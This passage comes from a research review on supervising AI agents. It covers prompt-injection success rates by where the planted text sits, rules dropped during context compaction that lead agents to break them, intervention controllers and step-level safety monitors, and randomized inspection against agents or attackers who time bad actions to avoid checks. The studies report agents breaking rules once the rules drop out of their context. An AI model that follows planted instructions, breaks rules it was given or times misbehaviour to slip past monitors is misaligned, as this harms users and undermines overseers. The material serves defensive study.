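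The effect of source is much clearer in the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a project's README or TODO file as when it appeared in a code or data file. For example, it obeyed a request to make a covert inventory of the project's files 86% of the time when the request was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file. This is reasonable up to a point, because a README often contains instructions for whoever works on the project.

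These results suggest why early steps can look dangerous. In the coding tasks, the user told the agent to look over the project and its documentation before starting work, so the files it trusted most were likely to be among the first it opened. Anyone who recorded only the step number would have concluded that the agent was easier to mislead early in a run. A supervisor who relied on that conclusion would miss a README that the agent opened at step 40.

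Exposure also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, but code and data files in 77% to 88%. Text in a README could therefore divert it in fewer than 5% of runs, even if it always followed that text. Text in a code file would divert it more often, even if it followed that text only one time in ten.

Attacks succeeded 24% of the time in short coding tasks and 11% in the longest ones, again counting only text that the agent read. This fits Rashidi's idea that ordinary material dilutes the planted text, although the reading-order experiment doesn't support it. Within a single document, planted text worked best at the end, where it diverted GPT-4o, an older model, 51% of the time, compared with 40% at the beginning. Mou and colleagues likewise found that planted text was most effective in the last fields of a tool result. So the text's position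 within a result may matter even if the result's position within the run does not.

Some current models followed the fixed text too rarely for a useful comparison between steps. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in at most 2.6% of runs in any of the three types of task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19% to 67%. A model that resists one text may still follow another. Guo and colleagues also trained a program to write more persuasive text, using only GPT-4o as the target. Its text diverted GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 test cases, and none of the standard texts worked on those cases.

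A supervisor often sees no sign of a failed attack. When an attack's text reached GPT-4o but the attack failed, the model ignored the text 81% of the time and explicitly refused less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused in a third of such cases. A run in which the agent never mentions an attack may therefore have contained one, and the same agent might respond differently the next time.

### When a clarification still helps

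The same kind of experiment can test text that helps the agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 tasks, each missing a goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background knowledge that the agent needed. The missing information arrived in a user message at one of five points in the run, and the agent could not ask for it.

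They set the points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the number of actions the same model needed when it had the full instructions from the start. They gave each model three attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks solved on MCP-Atlas, where agents use a variety of tools to answer requests in 6 to 20 actions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding tasks mentioned earlier.

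| Tasks and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
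| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run added 38 percentage points, while learning it at 30% added only 10. By 70%, it added nothing. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet, and the user wanted a CSV file. Without that detail, the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When a message with the CSV requirement arrived at the halfway point, two of the three models had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions.

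Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it, then

value of clarification at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so C(t) should rise fast. An input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier actions, but it often can. For example, a coding agent can rewrite a file. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the message about the goal that came latest in the run raised the share of solved tasks from 46% to 71%.

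The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification of any type after the midpoint is worse than none. For goals, inputs and constraints on SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better with late clarification than with none at every point tested. The largest late loss was for background knowledge on MCP-Atlas, where agents solved 40% of tasks when told at the 70% point and 60% when never told, but only five cases had a late message of this kind. For inputs on MCP-Atlas, the fall from 33% to 25% was about two cases out of 28. The results for constraints on MCP-Atlas are inconclusive, since knowing them from the start didn't help either.

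The steep decline for goals, from 78% to 50%, also comes from few cases. Of 18 combinations of model and task, 14 succeeded at the 10% point and nine at the 30% point. Rounding also makes the timing less precise. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% points both fall on the first action, and in a coding task that needs only one action, all five points coincide. This must flatten the curves somewhat, especially on SWE-Bench Pro.

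The safest conclusion is that an answer about the goal helps most when it comes early, and that how quickly its value falls with delay depends on how hard the work is to redo. A supervisor who notices a misunderstanding late in a coding task should still correct it.

Planted instructions seem to follow a different pattern from clarifications. The agent always received the clarification and had every reason to follow a message from its own user, so exposure was close to 1 and susceptibility was probably high. Later clarifications helped less because they could save less of the work. An attacker who wants the agent to send one email doesn't have this problem, because the agent can send it at step 3 or step 30. Delay alone therefore does little to weaken the attack.

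Agents often don't ask the user for information, even when they can. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, in which agents had a tool for asking the user questions and were warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

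Gulati and colleagues think these questions come too late when the goal is missing. That may be right, but their evidence comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point, since the models mostly failed even with full instructions. Asking more questions wasn't associated with more success either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude completed 11%.

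### When a summary drops a rule

Compaction can leave an agent without information that a clarification would supply, because the summary may omit a rule that the user or the organisation stated early on. Summaries mostly record the state of the task, and a rule that hasn't come up for a while may seem no longer relevant.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often this leads an agent to break a rule. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a long stretch of harmless work before receiving a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Seven models took nine such tests three times each under several conditions. A program checked the agent's final action, for instance by looking at the recipient's address.

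With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen didn't state the rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so slightly more than half of the refusals didn't depend on the rule.

Chen then had AI judges check which summaries still contained the rule. Violations occurred in none of the 90 runs where the rule survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These runs include some in which Chen had added text designed to push the rule out of the summary. A smaller check of 81 compacted runs, in which three judges voted, gave nearly the same result, with violations in none of the 18 runs where the rule survived and 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

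These 81 runs can be split into exposure and susceptibility, as with the attacks. The summary dropped the rule in 78% of the runs (exposure), and the agent then broke the rule in 40% of those (susceptibility). Multiplying the two gives 31%. The susceptibility is close to the 47% for agents that were never given the rule, so losing the rule from the summary seems enough to explain the violations.

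### Is the cause deletion or length?

An agent might also neglect an old rule that is still in its context because the context has become long. Chen tested this with GLM-5.1, which usually kept the rule when it wrote its own summaries.

| What GLM-5.1 had in its context | Violations |
|---|---|
| The full conversation of 5,900 tokens, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary without the rule | 60% |
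| The same summary with the rule put back | 0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the rule is present, so the missing rule caused the violations. The first row is weaker evidence about length, because a conversation of 5,900 tokens is short for a current agent, which may work with hundreds of thousands. Chen cites research by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as a conversation grew, even without compaction, so deletion may not be the only cause of violations.

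For five of the rules, Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure in the table comes from 15 runs.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1's good record came from its own summaries. It broke the rules in more than half of its runs when it was given DeepSeek's instead. Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failures, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs when DeepSeek acted on them and 33% when Claude did. But the summariser matters a great deal, and developers who test only the acting model would miss its effect.

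As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which occurred in 78% of runs after four rounds. The main experiment deliberately used a tight limit and always followed the summary with a forbidden request, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules. Many deployed runs never include such a request.

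### Organisational rules and safety norms

Five of the nine rules were organisational, meaning they banned something normally harmless. The other four were safety norms that models often respect without being told. After compaction, violations of the organisational rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of the safety norms rose by 6.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|
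| Write emails only in English | Organisational | 67 points |
| Don't email people outside the company | Organisational | 62 points |
| Don't spend more than $100 | Organisational | 43 points |
| Don't delete data from the live database | Safety | 14 points |
| Don't read secret login keys | Safety | 10 points |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety | 0 points |

A summary can drop a safety norm or a company's own rule, such as a ban on emails in French, but the model's training reinforces only the safety norm. A developer who checks only whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests after compaction will therefore be falsely reassured that it still follows the company's rules. Summer Yue's instruction not to act without her approval was vulnerable in the same way as a company rule, because tidying an inbox is a normal task for an email assistant.

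The effect also depended on where the rule came from. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which many harnesses don't compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Developers can easily move a rule to the system message, but users usually can't.

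### Putting the rule back

Chen tested a simple remedy in which the harness keeps a separate copy of each rule and adds it, word for word, after every compaction. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. The copied rule was about 47 tokens long, which is trivial in a context large enough to need compaction.

Reminders could make an agent refuse too much, so Chen also tested permitted requests in 84 runs, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the limit. Agents completed 99% of these requests when the rule was reinserted, compared with 90% when it appeared only in the original conversation. A short, prominent rule may be easier to apply correctly than one surrounded by earlier messages.

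This works only for rules that the harness can identify and copy. Many of the limits people place on an assistant are implied or spread over several messages, and Chen leaves those out. Still, compaction is easier to guard than most vulnerable moments in a run, because the harness triggers it and so can always check the summary before the agent continues.

### A missing rule and the chance to break it

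Chen's tests always gave the agent a forbidden request, but in ordinary work an agent may discover on its own that a forbidden action would be convenient. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied this in simulated workplaces with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were legitimate, nobody was attacking the agent, and there was always a permitted way to proceed. The researchers counted a violation only if an unauthorised action changed something, such as by deleting messages or cancelling a meeting.

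One experiment independently varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its summary had lost the rules, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. It included 1,200 runs across eight conditions and six kinds of work. Violations were concentrated in the two conditions where the rules were missing and a forbidden action was possible, with the rate reaching 55%. Pressure to finish did not produce many violations while the rules remained in view.

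An agent can't carry out an action that the environment doesn't allow, so violations require an opportunity by definition. Comparing agents with and without the rules is more informative. Across ten further kinds of work, agents without the rules committed violations in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the rules and left the forbidden actions available, the rate was zero.

Like Chen, the researchers separated the effects of compaction from those of deletion. Across four kinds of work, summaries that kept the rules led to no violations in 100 runs, while summaries that left them out led to violations in 87% of runs. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so these figures measure how often agents break a missing rule when they have the opportunity. Chen's experiment better shows how easily a rule gets lost, because the models wrote the summaries themselves.

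The forbidden actions in these tests often became available only after the agent had completed earlier steps. An agent could therefore lose a rule during compaction, work correctly for some time, and break the rule much later, when it first had the opportunity. The violation would appear in the transcript at that later step, but it was easiest to prevent during the compaction. A supervisor who watched the agent closely for a few steps after the compaction and saw nothing wrong could easily conclude that the summary was fine.

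## Experiments in choosing when to intervene

A supervisor who can step in only a few times during a run has to choose when. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied an early version of this problem. A trained game-playing agent, the teacher, could tell a student agent which action to take, but only a limited number of times. The teacher either gave its advice as early as possible or saved it for important states, which it recognised by a large gap between its best and worst action values. In Pac-Man, the same amount of advice helped students more when the teacher saved it for important states.

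Both versions had the same teacher and the same number of hints, so the difference came from the timing. Few later experiments are this easy to interpret. Many compare methods that also differ in the strength of the helper, the training data or the number of interventions, and any of these could explain a gain.

### Intervention value

Even in an important state, a hint is wasted if the student would have chosen correctly anyway, or if no action can help any more. A supervisor needs to know the intervention value, which is how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent continues. For an intervention i after history h, this is

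intervention value = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Q is the expected result of each choice, including its costs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, point out that monitors usually estimate something else, the probability that the agent will fail if it continues.

In an invented example, a monitor gives two states the same 80% risk of failure. In state A, a coding agent is editing the wrong file, and a stronger model would probably notice. In state B, the agent has deleted the only copy of some data it needs, so nobody can finish the task. Suppose half of the states with this score are like A, where the agent fails 60% of the time, and half are like B, where it always fails. The monitor's 80% is then correct on average.

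Success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, quitting scores 0, and calling in the stronger model subtracts 0.05. The stronger model succeeds 90% of the time in state A.

| Choice | State A | State B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Hand over to the stronger model | 0.75 | −1.05 | −0.15 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention value is 0.95 in state A and −0.05 in state B. A supervisor who sees only the score must treat the two states alike, and the best option is then to quit both, for an average of 0. A supervisor who could tell them apart would hand over in A and quit in B, for an average of 0.375. Zhang and colleagues define the loss from relying on a score g as this difference:

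Gap(g) = E[maxₐ Qₐ(h)] − E[maxₐ E[Qₐ(h) | g(h)]]

The first term is the average result of choosing using the whole history, and the second is the best average result of choosing using the score alone.

In the special case where the helper always succeeds, the agent's risk of failure is enough to decide when to intervene. Handing over has the same value at every step, so the only question is whether the agent is likely enough to fail to justify it.

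### Trying each choice from the same prefix

An ordinary record of a run shows only what followed the choice that was made, so Zhang and colleagues tried every choice from the same point. They used ALFWorld, the household simulation, with a limit of 20 steps per task and two small, older models as agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen step, checking that every step matched the original. From there they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to the simulator's built-in expert planner, and quitting. They scored the results as in the example above, but also deducted 0.01 per step.

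The results served as training data for controllers, which then had to choose on new tasks from the prefix alone. The researchers measured each controller's regret, the average number of points it lost by not making the best choice:

regret = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxₐ uₐ(hᵢ) − u_chosen(hᵢ)]

N is the number of test prefixes, and uₐ(hᵢ) is the score that choice a earned from prefix hᵢ. Each score came from a single run, so luck affected some of them. When the researchers repeated the runs five times on 72 prefixes, the best choice changed in only 4.2% of cases.

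A controller that acted on the predicted risk of failure had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for one that learned from the results of the different choices. But these two controllers differed in several ways. In a stricter comparison, the controllers learned to predict different things, but all used the same learning method and received the same 26 facts about the prefix, such as the step number and the type of action. All but the last in the table also used the same kind of decision rule, with two thresholds.

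| What the controller learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, mid-run test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The score if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The expert's score minus the agent's | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The expert's score | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

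Predicting the expert's score instead of predicting failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The helper and the inputs were the same, so this is good evidence for training monitors on the results of interventions. It supports better labels more than better timing, though, because the test covered only what to do at a given prefix and not which moment in a run was best for stepping in.

Predicting the difference between the expert's and the agent's scores worked less well than predicting the expert's score, even though the difference is the intervention value. This is because the controllers could also quit. A difference near zero may mean that both the expert and the agent would succeed or that both would fail, and quitting is right only if both would fail.

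The advantage also depended on a capable expert. When the researchers made the expert stop after two or three steps, controllers that predicted only the expert's success or score did worse on average than those that predicted failure. Only the controllers that predicted both scores kept an advantage.

Recalibrating a risk score didn't improve decisions about when to intervene. Platt scaling, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, cut the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006. The regret of decisions based on that confidence stayed at 0.318, because the scaling keeps the states in the same order. Above a predicted risk of 0.7, the best choice was to hand over at 46% of prefixes and to quit at 48%, and no threshold on the score separated the two groups.

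The main test used only two prefixes per task. The mid-run test used six evenly spaced points in each run, with these results for complete controllers:

- Acting on the risk of failure had a regret of 0.286.
- Handing over at every tested prefix had a regret of 0.263.
- The learned controller had a regret of 0.088.

Handing over every time did slightly better than acting on risk because it was the best choice at 78% of the prefixes. Quitting was best at 13% and continuing at 9%. Handing over a task that can't be saved loses at least 1.05 points more than quitting, so the prefixes where quitting was best account for more than half of the regret of always handing over. Much of the learned controller's advantage may therefore have come from quitting at the right time.

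### A trial with a real helper

The expert planner was an unusually good helper, so Zhang and colleagues also tested handing over to GPT-5.4 instead. The controllers ran live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks and could continue, hand over or quit after every step.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks quit | Success | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.39 |
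| Act on the risk of failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Learned controller | 35% | 28% | 45% | 0.02 |

The learned controller succeeded more often than the risk-based one while using GPT-5.4 less. Both had the same helper, so a stronger helper can't explain the difference. The learned controller must have made better choices about which tasks to hand over, when to hand them over, or which tasks to quit, but the trial doesn't separate these. A controller that handed over 35% of tasks at a fixed step would have shown how much timing mattered.

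The scoring penalized failure heavily, and quitting every task after one step would have scored −0.01. The learned controller scored barely better than that, but someone who cares mainly about finished tasks would still prefer the controller.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the agent received three correct actions and then continued alone. Regret fell from 0.245 with risk-based control to 0.169 with the learned controller. It fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA difference could be due to chance. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to make the same model work out its answer again.

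To see whether this weak intervention had limited the learned controller's advantage, the researchers recalculated the results as if the intervention always produced the right answer. The advantage rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA, so the weak intervention seems to have limited the gain on GSM8K. When the intervention always works, the true risk of failure is enough to decide when to intervene. Under the scoring used here, the right rule would be to intervene whenever that risk exceeded 1 in 15. The recalculated advantages therefore can't come from information missing from the true risk.

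Collecting results for both continuing and handing over took about twice as long as collecting them for continuing alone. In a separate ALFWorld test, the researchers ran only a quarter of the additional trials, concentrating them where the controller's predictions were most uncertain, and kept 92% of the gain.

### Stepping in before harm

These experiments measured task success, but a supervisor may care more about preventing harm. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The monitor can let the action proceed, pause the agent to ask a question, or stop it.

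Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna mark three steps in each harmful run, because labels that mark only the unsafe step don't show how early a monitor should act. The signal is where the risk first becomes visible, the boundary is where the agent breaks a rule, and the last preventable step is the one after which stepping in can no longer prevent the harm. The last preventable step is like a point of no return, except that it concerns harm and can come while the task is going well.

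Suppose an agent receives a suspicious request for customer records at step 4, copies the records to a shared folder at step 7, and sends out the link at step 9. The training rewards for the monitor would then be:

| Steps | Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4–6 | From the signal up to the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 7 | The boundary | −1 | 0 | +1 |
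| 8 | After the boundary | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 9 | The last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The penalty for acting before step 4 matters because early alarms can block legitimate work. An agent preparing an authorised report may handle personal data for several steps without doing anything wrong. To teach the monitor to recognise legitimate work, the researchers created pairs of runs that began the same way but differed in one detail, such as the recipient or a permission. In training, they also gave safe steps the same total weight as steps that required intervention, because the safe ones would otherwise have dominated.

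StepSafe, a monitor with 4 billion parameters, scored 53.0 on Youden's J across five safety benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for the competing open-source monitor. Youden's J is the share of unsafe cases a monitor catches minus the share of safe cases it wrongly flags, in percentage points. StepSafe also had new training examples and extra training in how to justify its decisions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the timing rewards contributed. The labels may also be unreliable, since annotators of failed runs often disagreed about which step was decisive. StepSafe helps decide when to interrupt, but it still reads every action, so it doesn't reduce the amount of monitoring.

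### Predicting when to restart

A simple intervention for coding agents is to abandon the run and start again. This helped when researchers used measured success rates to choose when to restart, but measuring those rates takes hundreds of continuations per run. A monitor in ordinary use therefore has to predict failure from the run so far. The general-purpose monitor tested on Terminal-Bench did this poorly, but Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model specifically to do it.

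Researchers used SWE-bench Verified to test a monitor that triggers a restart when a run appears to be failing. The coding model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6% of tasks without restarts. They set the monitor to raise a false alarm in about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Their own restart method, designed to account for useful edits that a failing run may still contain, raised the success rate to 71.8%, while a cold restart raised it to only 66.8%.

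At this setting, the monitor would interrupt about 17 good runs in every 100. Restarts have to recover most of these before they can produce any gain, which may be why cold restarts achieved almost nothing. The five-point difference between the two methods shows the benefit of a better restart. Testing whether the monitor chose good moments would require a comparison with restarting at a fixed step.

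### Checking the outside world on a budget

Timing has a clearer effect in the related problem of deciding when to look something up. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to release an order once a supplier's website shows that it has passed inspection. Each check takes time and may cost money, and the agent may have many such instructions waiting.

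An experiment on PM-Bench, which simulates a week of events, tested ways of scheduling an agent's checks. Checking everything relevant would have taken about 209 checks a week, but the agent was allowed 10 or 21. Three fixed rules used the same learned estimate of which checks were useful and differed only in how they spread the checks over time. The first checked at regular intervals, the second concentrated on the periods when an event was due, and the third did the same as the second but checked less often after finding no change.

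The researchers compared these rules with a policy that learned when to save checks for later. They trained it on the best schedules for past weeks, worked out in hindsight. The table shows how many checks each fixed rule needed to match the learned policy's results, as a multiple of the number that policy used.

| Weekly budget | Near due times | Near due times, fewer after no change | Regular intervals |
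|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.2–4.7 |
| 21 checks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.5–4.1 |

When both were allowed the same number of checks, the learned policy scored 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than the due-time rule on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary actions. But comparing the two fixed rules gives clearer evidence about timing, because both used the same estimate of usefulness. Concentrating checks near due times required about a third as many checks as spacing them at regular intervals.

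To isolate the benefit of planning ahead, Di and colleagues also trained two policies with the same inputs and learning method. One learned to imitate schedules that considered only the current step, and the other learned to imitate schedules that considered the whole week. When checks were scarce, at 21 a week, planning ahead added 0.4 points, or 0.8 when the researchers put more events into the same week. With 31 or 42 checks, it added nothing, because there were enough for every useful occasion.

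A direct comparison of the ideal schedules confirmed that this small gain came from timing. Planning for the whole week was better by 0.7 points when both schedules used 10 checks, and by 0.4 points when both used 21. The advantage disappeared when both had to make the same number of checks at each step.

These results support checking more often at some times than others when there is a clue about when something will happen. A supervisor usually has no such clue about when an agent will make a mistake, and an attacker could avoid checks that follow a predictable schedule.

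### Training on selected steps

Researchers face the same choice in training, where they can spend effort on every step of a run or only on some. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on steps where a different action led to success.

The researchers started from runs in which the agent had failed. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, proposed five alternative actions and rated both these and the agent's own action from 0 to 1. If the agent's action scored below 0.45 and an alternative scored above 0.65, the researchers replaced the agent's action with the alternative and let the agent continue alone. They kept the step only if the agent then succeeded. They trained the agent on each pair of original and replacement actions with direct preference optimization, as Microsoft had done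 with pivotal tokens. This training used only 16% of the steps.

| Training method | GAIA (103 text-only questions) | XBench-DeepSearch (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.9% | 23% |
| Imitating the agent's own successful runs | 34.9% | 20% |
| Comparing whole successful and failed runs | 38.9% | 22% |
| Rating every step with Claude | 38.9% | 25% |
| Comparing steps from successful and failed runs | 44.6% | 24% |
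| Selected steps with tested alternatives | 49.5% | 29% |

The selected steps gave the best results on both tests, but they beat the next-best alternative by only about five questions on GAIA and four on XBench.

Testing the alternatives seems to have mattered more than Claude's selection of steps. Without the tests, accuracy on GAIA fell to 43.6%, even with 4,126 training examples instead of 671. Without the selection by ratings, accuracy was 48.5%, about one question lower than with the full method, but this took 1,967 examples. The selection therefore mainly reduced the number of training examples needed.

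Using a stronger model, Claude, to supply the preferred actions also contributed to the gain. When the agent supplied them itself, accuracy rose to 42.7%, achieving half of the total gain. The experiment didn't test training on randomly chosen steps with equally good alternatives, so it can't show how much of the gain came from training at the right moments.

One success also doesn't prove that a step was critical. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success from some step whatever it does there. If researchers try five alternatives, at least one will succeed 67% of the time, and the step will look critical. Researchers would expose many of these cases by also rerunning the original action, as Canale and Soulis did when they tested repairs.

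Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used a method that needs no stronger model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent by reinforcement learning, which normally gives every step in a run the same credit. In each run, they chose up to four steps, restored the files as they were, and had the agent take a different action and continue. The credit for the original action was the difference between the two results:

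credit at step t = R(original run) − R(alternative run)

R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one run, the agent read a test file at step 3, found the number it needed and succeeded. In the alternative run, it read the documentation and failed, so the decision to read the test file received a credit of 1. With only one alternative run per step, some of this credit reflects luck.

After 40 hours of training on the same hardware, the agent that used alternative runs to assign credit to its actions solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training covered more runs in that time, 37,824 instead of 24,000. In a shorter experiment, the researchers instead trained the agent on an alternative run whenever the alternative succeeded and the original failed. That agent solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 36.2% with credit assignment and 33.3%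 with ordinary training. The extra runs were therefore more useful for judging the agent's actions than for supplying better ones.

The method chose steps where the agent was uncertain, preferring edits and other commands to reading. To test this, the researchers tried alternatives at steps selected in different ways in 300 runs. The credit, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.21 at the chosen steps and 0.11 at both random and evenly spaced ones. Large differences in outcome were therefore more common at the chosen steps. The researchers also report that selecting steps by both uncertainty and type of action trained a better agent than using either alone, which is some evidence that the choice of steps mattered.

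Concentrating the alternative runs on still fewer steps did not help. With four alternatives for each original run, trying one at each of four steps gave a success rate of 36.2%, two at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and all four at a single step gave 35.0%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the order could be due to chance. The time needed to restore the files mattered more. When the researchers simulated restores that took four times as long, the agent completed fewer than half as many training runs in the same period, and its success rate fell to 33.2%, no better than ordinary training.

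## Dividing a fixed inspection budget across steps

People who supervise agents often have time for only a few checks per run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention. The best allocation depends on whether the trouble comes from accidents or from an opponent. Accidental errors happen whether or not anyone is watching, but an opponent, such as an attacker who plants instructions or an agent that misbehaves on purpose, can choose a moment when a check is unlikely.

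### One check for three steps

In a hypothetical run of three steps, a bad action would cause a loss of 10 at the first step, 4 at the second and 1 at the third. The supervisor can check one of the three steps before the agent carries it out, and a check always prevents the loss at that step. The intervention value of a check that finds a bad action is therefore the loss it prevents.

Suppose the agent makes one accidental error, equally likely to fall on any step. With no check, the expected loss is (10 + 4 + 1)/3, or 5. Checking the first step lowers it to 1.67, the second to 3.67 and the third to 4.67, so the supervisor should check the first step in every run. If instead 60% of errors came at the second step and 20% at each of the others, the second step would be the better one to check, because doing so would prevent an average loss of 2.4, compared with 2 for the first.

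An opponent can exploit a fixed rule. If the supervisor always checks the first step, the opponent acts at the second and causes a loss of 4. Picking a step at random with equal probabilities is even worse, because the first step goes unchecked two times in three and an opponent who acts there causes an expected loss of 6.67.

### Finding the best probabilities

Game theorists have studied such problems since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) examines how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in arms control, auditing and environmental protection, and treats an inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate.

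Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, worked on a version with many targets and few guards, such as air marshals on passenger flights. The defender first commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities through surveillance, but not which targets have a guard on a given day, and then attacks wherever the expected gain is highest. To hold that gain down to v, the defender must cover a target with a probability of at least

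q = (v − Uᵤ)/(U꜀ − Uᵤ)

where Uᵤ is the attacker's gain from an uncovered target and U꜀ the gain from a covered one. In the three-step run, suppose the opponent gains whatever the supervisor loses, and gains nothing if caught. Then Uᵤ is the loss L and U꜀ is 0, which gives

q = max(0, 1 − v/L)

The maximum is there because a step with a loss below v needs no checks. The supervisor wants the smallest v that one check can achieve. If the first two steps share the check, their probabilities must add up to 1:

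(1 − v/10) + (1 − v/4) = 1

This gives v = 2.86, with inspection probabilities of 0.714 for the first step and 0.286 for the second. The third step's loss of 1 is below 2.86, so leaving it unchecked is correct.

| How the supervisor uses the check | Expected loss, accidental error | Expected loss, opponent who knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Equal chance for every step | 3.33 | 6.67 |
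| Always the first step | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| First step 0.714, second step 0.286 | 2.24 | 2.86 |

The inspection probabilities are uneven because the first step needs more checking to become as unattractive to the opponent as the second. The choice of which step to inspect must still be random, because an opponent who could predict that choice would act at the other step.

The random schedule protects against an opponent, but if all errors are accidental, it loses 0.57 more than always checking the first step. A supervisor who expects both accidental errors and opponents has to estimate how common each is. In this example, the random schedule is better only if opponents cause more than a third of the bad actions.

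### Opponents who can see the checks

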